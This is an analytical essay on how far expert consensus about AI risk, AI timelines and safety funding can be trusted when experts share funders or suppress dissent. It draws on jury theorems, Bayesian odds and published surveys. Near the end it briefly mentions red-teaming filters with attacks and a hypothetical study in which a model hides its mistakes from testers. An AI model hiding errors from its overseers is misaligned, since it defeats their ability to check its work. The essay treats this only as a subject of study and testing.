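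Larger groups do better because their members make different mistakes and outvote one another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this independence is harder to achieve than it looks. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they may still make the same mistake for a common reason, such as having all read about the same misleading experiment. Similarly, two grantees who share a funder but have never met may both endorse a claim because they know their programme officer believes it.

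Theorists have tried to address this by holding the shared evidence fixed. Experts who have seen the same evidence may still make independent mistakes in interpreting it. But when the evidence is misleading, each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding experts makes a wrong majority more likely. If the shared evidence misleads experts on one question in five, even a majority of a million experts will be wrong on about one in five. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem of this kind and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

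### How many independent experts a group is worth

Suppose n experts each estimate a number, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. (Here r is a correlation, not the share of lost funding that other funders would replace.) The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent experts has a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise:

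m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed how dependence between sources reduces the information they provide. If the correlation between experts' errors is r = 0.2, 50 experts count as about 4.6 independent ones. Consulting another 50 raises that only to 4.8, and no number of experts can raise it above 1/r, which is 5.

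| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 50 experts | 200 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The correlation between experts' judgements can reach 0.2 even when they think for themselves most of the time. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, considered voters who each copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise use their own judgement. If the leader is as reliable as they are, the correlation between two votes is the square of the copying probability, so copying 45% of the time produces a correlation of 0.2. If they copied only 10% of the time, the correlation would be 0.01, and 50 experts would count as about 34 independent ones.

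Studies of real experts have found much higher correlations. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu report an average of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast page sales at *Time* magazine, and figures from 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economics and sport. At 0.60, the 13 forecasters would count as 1.6 independent ones. But the formula requires the correlation between forecasters' errors, and forecasts can also be correlated because they track the same facts. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would always agree. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agreed mainly because the pieces of evidence they used were closely related, so experts could agree closely without a common funder.

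Errors are easier to measure when researchers know the right answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. Ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three models from three companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and they counted as only 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. AI models are a poor guide to how often human experts share mistakes, but these results show that judges from different organisations aren't necessarily independent.

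The formula covers only the effect of dependence on the variance of an average. Suppose everyone in Orla's survey raises their own estimate of AI risk by four percentage points to please the foundation. The average will be four points too high even if r is zero, and a larger survey will only make the wrong figure look more precise. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a less extreme example, a panel of twelve whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements cuts random noise to 29% of one member's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent members would.

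Hossain and colleagues point out that the formula does not predict how often a majority is right either. Two hypothetical fields each have 51 experts and an opinion leader, and each of these people is right 70% of the time. In one field, everybody copies the leader on the same fifth of the questions and thinks independently on the rest. In the other, each expert copies the leader on a different, randomly chosen 45% of the questions. The correlation between votes is 0.2 in both fields, but the majority is right 94% of the time in the first and only 71% in the second, where the leader has some influence on every question. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical work that reached the same general conclusion.

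In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) used studies in which researchers could compare experts' estimates with the true values and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. When experts' central estimates were more dependent, panels did worse on one measure of accuracy and better on another.

### When doubters endorse the claim anyway

Experts may agree on a false claim because they make the same mistakes, or because some of them privately doubt it but don't say so. The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, describes a test by Alvin Goldman that applies to both cases. Another expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that she is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A follower who repeats whatever his guru says therefore adds no evidence beyond the guru's opinion.

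Suppose each expert privately endorses a claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, and that their judgements are otherwise independent. One candid endorsement then favours the claim by 0.7 / 0.3, or 7 to 3. Ten of them favour it by

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1.

Now suppose that half of the experts who privately disagree endorse the claim anyway. The probability that an expert endorses it becomes

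- 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 if the claim is true;
- 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 if the claim is false.

Ten endorsements now favour the claim by only (0.85 / 0.65)¹⁰, or about 15 to 1. A reader who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true should be 99.8% confident after ten endorsements from candid experts, but only 62% confident after ten from this group.

The fall is so large because a false claim has more doubters than a true one, so suppressing doubts adds 35 percentage points to the endorsement rate of a false claim and only 15 to that of a true one. This makes the two harder to tell apart. Even a little suppression has a large effect when the evidential strengths of the endorsements are multiplied together.

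| Doubters who endorse anyway | Weight of ten endorsements | Weight of one open dissent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,800 to 1 in favour | 7 to 3 against |
| 25% | 130 to 1 in favour | 7 to 3 against |
| 50% | 15 to 1 in favour | 7 to 3 against |
| 75% | 3 to 1 in favour | 7 to 3 against |
| All | None | Nobody dissents |

An open dissent is as strong evidence against a claim in a dependent group as in a candid one. If only half of the doubters speak up, an expert has a 0.15 probability of dissenting when the claim is true and 0.35 when it is false. Both figures are half of what they would be in a candid group, so their ratio is the same. One dissent offsets about three endorsements in this group, compared with one in a candid group.

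This assumes that dissenters mean what they say, and that doubters are equally likely to speak up whether or not they are right. But an expert might dissent to look clever. If 5% of those who privately agreed dissented anyway, a dissent from the half-suppressed group would count for about 2 to 1 instead of 7 to 3. If doubters with better evidence were more willing to speak, a dissent would count for more.

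### Doubters who abstain

Doubters mislead readers less by abstaining than by falsely endorsing a claim. Suppose half of the doubters decline to answer and everyone else answers candidly. The probability of an endorsement is still 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so each endorsement keeps its full weight as evidence. An abstention and an open dissent each have a probability of 0.15 if the claim is true and 0.35 if it is false, so they count equally against the claim.

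Readers can use this information only if they know how many people declined. If a survey invites 15 experts and ten endorse the claim while five don't reply, the result favours the claim by (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Someone who saw only the ten endorsements would calculate 4,800 to 1. An open letter creates this problem if it lists its signatories but not the people who refused to sign.

Many experts are too busy to answer surveys. If 40% of the experts did not respond, whatever they believed, and half of the doubters among the rest abstained, the probability that an expert stayed silent would be 0.49 if the claim were true and 0.61 if it were false. Each silence would then be weak evidence against the claim, but the same survey as a whole would favour the claim by about 1,600 to 1. An option such as "I have a view but prefer not to give it" would help to separate cautious experts from busy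 ones, as long as choosing it did not itself look like dissent.

### Unanimity and large majorities

Readers seldom know how many experts are hiding doubts, but complete agreement gives some reason to suspect strong pressure to conform, since such pressure makes complete agreement more likely. Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a large majority with some dissent can therefore be stronger evidence than unanimity.

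In his example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all the others adopt the majority's opinion. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 would accept the theory with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The theory gets the most support when about 95 experts accept it. If all 100 do, it gets only about as much support as it would from 86.

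Independent experts make mistakes even when a theory is true, so without groupthink the chance that all 49 would accept a true theory is only 0.6%. Groupthink could easily produce unanimity, so unanimity makes groupthink a much more plausible explanation. If groupthink did cause the agreement, the last 49 endorsements add no evidence for the theory.

The earlier example with ten experts shows how much depends on the kind of pressure a reader suspects.

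| What the reader suspects | All ten endorse | Nine endorse and one dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is candid | 4,800 to 1 | 880 to 1 |
| 10% chance that half of the doubters endorse anyway | 33 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 10% chance that all the doubters endorse anyway | 1.3 to 1 | 880 to 1 |

A 10% probability that dissent is partly suppressed removes most of the evidential value of unanimous agreement, but unanimity is still better evidence than agreement among nine out of ten experts. Unanimity is the weaker evidence only in the last row, where a single dissent would prove that the suspected pressure did not exist. Dellsén's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a field in which almost nobody dares to dissent than for one in which some people do. AI safety looks more like a field in which some people dissent, since several grantees and former grantees have openly disagreed with their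 main funder.

Dellsén accepts that his result depends on the probabilities a reader starts with. He also limits it to questions on which experts could reasonably be wrong, so it gives no reason to trust astronomers less because they all agree that the Earth is round. His proofs rely on simplifications that critics might call unrealistic, such as assuming that experts who think for themselves will never agree on a false theory, but he argues that simplified models can still show which factors matter.

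If the only critic of a foundation's view is a professor with tenure and other sources of money, her dissent does not show that the foundation's grantees feel free to disagree. Dissent from someone whose grant was up for renewal would be better evidence of that.

Open dissent may also make other people's answers more informative. Dellsén cites experiments in which pressure to conform was strongest when the majority was unanimous and fell sharply when anyone disagreed. A funder that demanded near-unanimity before trusting its advisers would give doubters another reason to keep quiet. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* similarly argues that holding scientists to that standard damages both deliberation and openness.

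### Miller's three conditions

Miller argues, without assigning probabilities, that people should defer to a consensus when shared knowledge best explains it. Experts sometimes agree for other reasons. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a report on atomic radiation that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

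Miller lists three conditions that make knowledge the best explanation. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

1. **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by the claim and agree on what would count as evidence for it.
2. **Varied lines of evidence.** Different methods seem to support the same conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

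Without shared standards, people may seem to agree only because they use the same words. Miller's example is a 1994 United Nations conference on population, whose final document used terms such as "reproductive rights" that countries could interpret in their own ways. Likewise, if one of Orla's colleagues thinks a "global catastrophe" means a million deaths and another thinks it means human extinction, they may give the same probability for different events.

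Steve Fuller, another philosopher, worries that shared standards are not enough for genuine agreement and that experts must also understand a theory in the same way. Miller replies that physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means but use the same mathematics, so they genuinely agree on its predictions. A consensus can therefore be genuine but cover less than its supporters claim.

The case for social diversity rests on a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that studies of patients and chemical analyses of smoke both support this conclusion. Then it emerges that tobacco companies funded every study, directly or indirectly. The evidence still comes from several methods, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. To restore confidence in the conclusion, researchers without such ties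 would have to reach it too.

A field whose experts mostly depend on one funder does badly on the third condition, even if they use many different methods. So would a field that became uniform through selection, even if nobody in it hid a doubt. But diversity doesn't guarantee knowledge, because different biases can push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies profited from long-term treatment with antacids. Miller uses this case to explain why he requires varied evidence as well as varied people.

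Others may object that science produced many good theories while it excluded women and most of the world's population. Miller answers that diversity is a matter of degree, and that agreement in those fields was probably weaker evidence than people thought at the time. In practice, his conditions can also conflict in a small field. Experts are most likely to share standards if they trained together and read the same papers, but this also makes their mistakes more alike.

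Dependence is not always a fault. Scientists criticise one another's arguments and divide up work that no individual could do alone. Miller points out that this makes their opinions dependent but gives readers good reason to trust the result. Fifty experts who have checked one another's work may deserve more confidence than five who have never spoken, even if the formula counts both groups as five. Mutual criticism justifies this confidence only if the critics are candid, which is the problem discussed in premise 3.

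### The charge of genetic fallacy

Premise 5 concerns only how much the experts' agreement adds to the other evidence. It would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it, to argue that a claim must be false because its supporters benefit from it. Experts may have a financial reason to say that AI is dangerous, and AI may be dangerous anyway. Miller makes the same distinction when he writes that a claim may be true and well supported even if the consensus on it is not based on knowledge.

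Suppose a reader starts out undecided and then finds that experiments favour a claim by 4 to 1. She should be 80% confident before hearing from the experts. If their opinions provide separate evidence, ten endorsements from the half-suppressed group multiply her odds by 15, to about 60 to 1, and raise her confidence to 98%. If every doubter would endorse the claim regardless, the endorsements add nothing and she should stay at 80%. Learning that the experts had a motive to agree can remove the support she drew from their agreement, but it gives her no reason to go below 80%.

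Experts form their opinions partly from the experiments, so their endorsements partly repeat the same evidence. Someone who can judge the experiments herself therefore learns less from the experts' agreement. A politician or journalist who can't judge them has to rely on the experts, and so is misled the most if some experts are hiding doubts.

A motive can also weaken what looks like direct evidence. Most readers know an experiment only through a report by the people who ran it, who may have left out unfavourable results. In the smoking example, the tobacco money casts doubt on the studies as well as on the scientists' opinions of them. If researchers without that money repeated the studies and got the same results, the findings would regain most of their weight.

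## Which claims of agreement in AI safety are exposed

People who want stricter AI policy often appeal to expert agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI could be catastrophic. It cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of prominent people, warnings from the heads of AI companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. It also cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But the 2023 statement does not list who refused to sign it, and 62% of the surveyed researchers gave a chance below 10%.

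How far to discount a claim of agreement depends on who answered, whom they depend on and what answer that funder or employer would like. It also depends on how the answers were collected and whether anyone can check them. Respondents have different incentives. The director of a nonprofit that tries to prevent AI catastrophes has a reason to call the risk large, while an engineer at an AI company has a reason to call the company's safeguards adequate. A professor may gain standing among colleagues by keeping her distance from both.

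| Claim | Who was asked | Whom they depend on | Answer that would please | How answers were collected | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | AI researchers in general | Mostly universities and companies | The risk is small | Emailed survey with payment | None in advance |
| The same claim | Leaders in AI safety | Often philanthropic funders | The risk is large | Survey of invited guests | None in advance |
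| Human-level AI will arrive soon | AI researchers, safety leaders, economists, forecasters | Universities, companies, funders | Soon, for companies and safety funders | Surveys, some repeated | Shorter-term forecasts that come due |
| Particular research agendas deserve money | Mostly safety researchers and leaders | Funders of those agendas | Whatever the funder backs | Interviews and invited surveys | Of results, but not of priorities |
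| A company's safeguards are adequate | Its staff and outside evaluators | The company, for pay or access | They are adequate | Company reports and outside reviews | Attempts to break them |

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures on extinction risk from AI come from AI Impacts, a small research organisation that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

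Open Philanthropy recommended a $345,000 grant for an AI Impacts survey. The grant was awarded in August 2023, two months before the survey (Good Ventures, *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Open Philanthropy also lists several grants for the organisation's general costs, bringing the total to at least $1.38 million. AI Impacts therefore depended to some extent on a funder that was convinced the risk was serious.

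Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey did not depend on AI safety funders. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading venues. Even if all of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025 had been on that list, they would have made up only 5% or 6% of it. Most of the others probably worked for universities or companies that benefit when the public trusts AI, so any pressure on them would more likely have lowered their estimates of AI risk than raised them.

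A survey's funder could still influence the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take one survey but declined after reading its questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the charge of pleasing funders by arguing that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents, in order to reduce bias. Outsiders cannot easily check the first point. The survey's design and results are more persuasive. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave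 a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the result.

People who did not respond are a bigger problem. Only 15% of those contacted took part, and 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who did not respond would have put the chance below 5%, the true share would be about 9%. That is very unlikely, but some people do refuse for Dietterich's reasons. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that opinions might explain about a tenth of the refusals.

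The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not released its results when it published the FAQ. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, began monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Open Philanthropy recommended $1.07 million for this panel. It also recommended $10.08 million for the institute's other work (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

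The panel's results are not what one would expect from a surveyor trying to please that funder. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts also expect much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

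### Why groups disagree about extinction

Several groups have estimated the risk of extinction or something close to it.

| Group | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2022 | The same | 2% |
| AI experts | 2022 | The same | 3% |
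| General experts on existential risk | 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | – | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% |

The wording differs too much for exact comparisons. Even small changes can matter. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a case in which a change of wording lowered a median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

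Still, the leaders' 25% is far above the 5% that AI researchers gave. The leaders answered in February 2026, before an invitation-only summit, and many of them probably ran organisations that depend on grants. Fear of disappointing a funder could have raised their estimates. But they have spent years studying the subject and may know something that most AI researchers do not. Selection could also explain the gap, since few people who think the risk is tiny would devote their careers to it.

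The Harvard audience suggests that selection can affect a group's estimates without any pressure from funders. Few audience members would lose a grant by calling the risk small, yet the audience's median estimate before the event was about twice the leaders'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers partly to who chose to attend, and partly to the wording and the two years between the surveys. A large gap between two groups is therefore poor evidence that a funder caused it. The superforecasters' low figure isn't necessarily accurate either, because they may know less about AI.

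The summit's organisers could not distinguish between these explanations using the answers they published. They would have needed untraceable answers for comparison, or a record of what the leaders believed before they entered the field. They also included only the 59 respondents who agreed to publication, which they acknowledged as a further source of bias.

The available comparisons do not show company staff playing down the risk more than academics do. According to AI Impacts, the median estimate of the risk in 2023 was at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, and the share was about the same in industry and academia.

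That 3% is consistent with the 5%, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which she can already see. But it does contradict any claim that extinction is AI researchers' main concern.

These comparisons could easily miss moderate pressure. "Industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most powerful models. Also, when many people choose the same round number, the median can stay the same even if some answers are distorted. On one set of AI Impacts' extinction questions, the answer at the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the median. If one company researcher in twenty had believed 10% but written 1%, the median for a group with the same spread of answers would still have been 5%.

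### When human-level AI will arrive

Forecasts of human-level AI also differ between groups, but they differ even more depending on the question. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Other researchers answered a very similar question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Because the two groups were chosen at random from the same respondents, differences in knowledge or dependence on funders can't explain the 69-year gap.

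Newer surveys give earlier or similar dates. The leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median of 2033 for AI that can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 for AI that beats most professionals at non-physical work. These dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that a median chance of 80%. A panellist who gave the median answer to every question would therefore reach an overall chance of 50% only when the conditional chance was 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), between 2050 and 2065.

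The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel when most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. In an earlier question about scenarios for 2030, it asked respondents what share of the panel would choose each one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objects that the institute then presented the average share as a probability. Suppose a respondent is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panellists to call it rapid. The institute would count her as giving rapid progress a 23% chance, although she thinks it will not happen.

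Companies and safety funders might both welcome a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon. A company can use it to attract investors, and a nonprofit can use it to argue that its work is urgent. Agreement between their staff is therefore weaker evidence for the forecast than it would be if their interests conflicted.

Some of the shorter-term forecasts can already be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

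In April 2026 the institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These results suggest that the broad panel has underestimated how fast AI would progress, which makes knowledge a more plausible explanation for the safety leaders' earlier dates. They do not confirm 2033, since AI could do well on programming tests and still struggle with many jobs. Other forecasters have a more mixed record. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the average forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

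### Company staff and economists

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people in different kinds of jobs the same questions, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Open Philanthropy funded this study too.

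Every group expected annual US economic growth of about 2.5% in the years to 2030. The groups differed more when they imagined that AI would surpass people at most tasks by then. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%, superforecasters 4.0%, the public 4.5%, and company staff and policy researchers together 5.3%. Karger and colleagues found that these differences were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

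Opinions within each group would be closer together if employers largely determined what people said, so their spread is some evidence against strong pressure, at least on economic questions. The economists' lower forecast also has an explanation other than their salaries. They cited history, in which even important technologies spread slowly.

Karger and colleagues combined company staff with policy researchers in most of their analyses. Suppose, with invented figures, that company staff expected growth of 7% and policy researchers 3.5%. The combined forecast would look moderate and hide the difference readers most needed to see. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and the company staff who took part may have been unusually willing to talk to outsiders.

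Surveying the same people repeatedly could give better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has answers from 264 experts and superforecasters, collected in surveys about nine months apart. If a few dozen of them later moved from universities or nonprofits to AI companies, it could compare the changes in their estimates with those of colleagues who stayed. A fall in their estimates of risk could still mean they had learned something reassuring inside the company. But if they also gave higher estimates in a confidential survey than in public, pressure would be the better explanation.

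### Which research deserves money

Opinions on research funding are the most exposed, because the people asked often work on the research in question and nobody can look up the right answer. Grace and colleagues found that 70% of AI researchers wanted society to give work on safety a higher priority in 2023, up from 49% in 2016. Most AI researchers would gain little from an AI safety grant, so this is fairly good evidence of broad support, but it does not help a funder choose between testing AI systems and securing them against theft.

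Funders turn to specialists for advice. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which FAR.AI published in 2024, draws on 17 interviews from the previous year or so. The interviewees were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (studying the internal workings of AI models), testing models from the outside, and governance. They disagreed more than the interviewer had expected. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. But all 17 already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several also criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group, but nobody from it was available for an interview.

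By February 2026, opinion among leaders looked different. When the summit's organisers asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents put technical safety research in their top three, and advocacy and policy ranked higher. Attendees also slightly favoured spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over, while 43 of 59 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

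Some of those attendees were presumably arguing against their own budgets, which suggests candour, but they may have been following a new fashion. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar outlooks and promoted memos on AI-enabled human takeover before polling the attendees. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. The critic also thought the question was ambiguous, because some people may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

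The organisers reported broad agreement that AI safety lacked talented people more than money. The choice of whom to invite could have produced this agreement even if everyone answered honestly. People who run successful organisations have usually found funding and now have trouble hiring. People whose projects closed for lack of a grant would probably have answered differently, but they were less likely to be invited.

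Training affects such opinions too. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in academia. Respondents broadly agreed that studies of how AI affects people are valuable, but those with technical backgrounds rated such studies lower and worked less with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues attribute this partly to unfamiliarity with the methods. Most of their interviewees had experience of research with people, which may have biased the interviews in favor of such studies. A panel of engineers could therefore agree that software testing deserves funding because it is the work they know, even if none of them fears a funder.

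### Whether a company's safeguards are adequate

A company's employees know the most about its safeguards and have the clearest reason to praise them. Outside evaluators may depend on the company for access, and a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight has a reason to find faults. Nobody appears to have published a survey comparing what these groups think of the same company's safeguards.

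Surveys of wider expert opinion cannot replace expert feedback on specific safety claims. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts and found that most thought AI governance was failing (CFR, 2026). They also feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. These concerns are a reason to want independent checks, but they are little evidence of whether one company's filters stop one kind of misuse.

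Outsiders can test that narrower claim by attacking the filters. A single attack that others can repeat refutes the claim that a safeguard always works, no matter who found it or who paid for the work. Showing that a safeguard is reliable takes much more evidence. If testers make 300 random attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would succeed, they would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. These limits apply only to random attempts, so they may not hold against a skilled attacker, who chooses attempts deliberately.

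No number of attacks can settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement. METR and Anthropic could disagree about a warning threshold even though METR had seen much of Anthropic's internal evidence. When a company reports that its experts consider its safeguards adequate, it therefore matters which parts of that claim outsiders have tested, because agreement among the company's own staff adds very little support for the untested parts.

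### Results that others can reproduce

Some claims in AI safety depend very little on expert agreement. If a laboratory reports that a model solves a third of a set of programming problems, or that a certain prompt gets past a filter, another team with access to the model can repeat the test. A funder's preferences may have determined who ran the first experiment, but they can't make the result replicate when a rival tries to disprove it.

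This advantage is partly theoretical so far. None of the alignment papers in Navaie's small sample cited independent checks. Only one in ten met the standard for transparency and disclosure, and four reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under attack.

Forecasting from an experiment also brings judgement back in. Suppose Orla's group shows that a model hides its mistakes from testers in 12% of trials. Another group can check that figure. It is harder to establish whether more capable models will do the same outside the laboratory, though experiments on each new model would help. Orla's estimate that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within twenty years rests on many further assumptions, and so does her programme officer's estimate of 15%. Her grant could affect her answer on a survey far more easily than it could affect the result a competitor gets from repeating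 her experiment.
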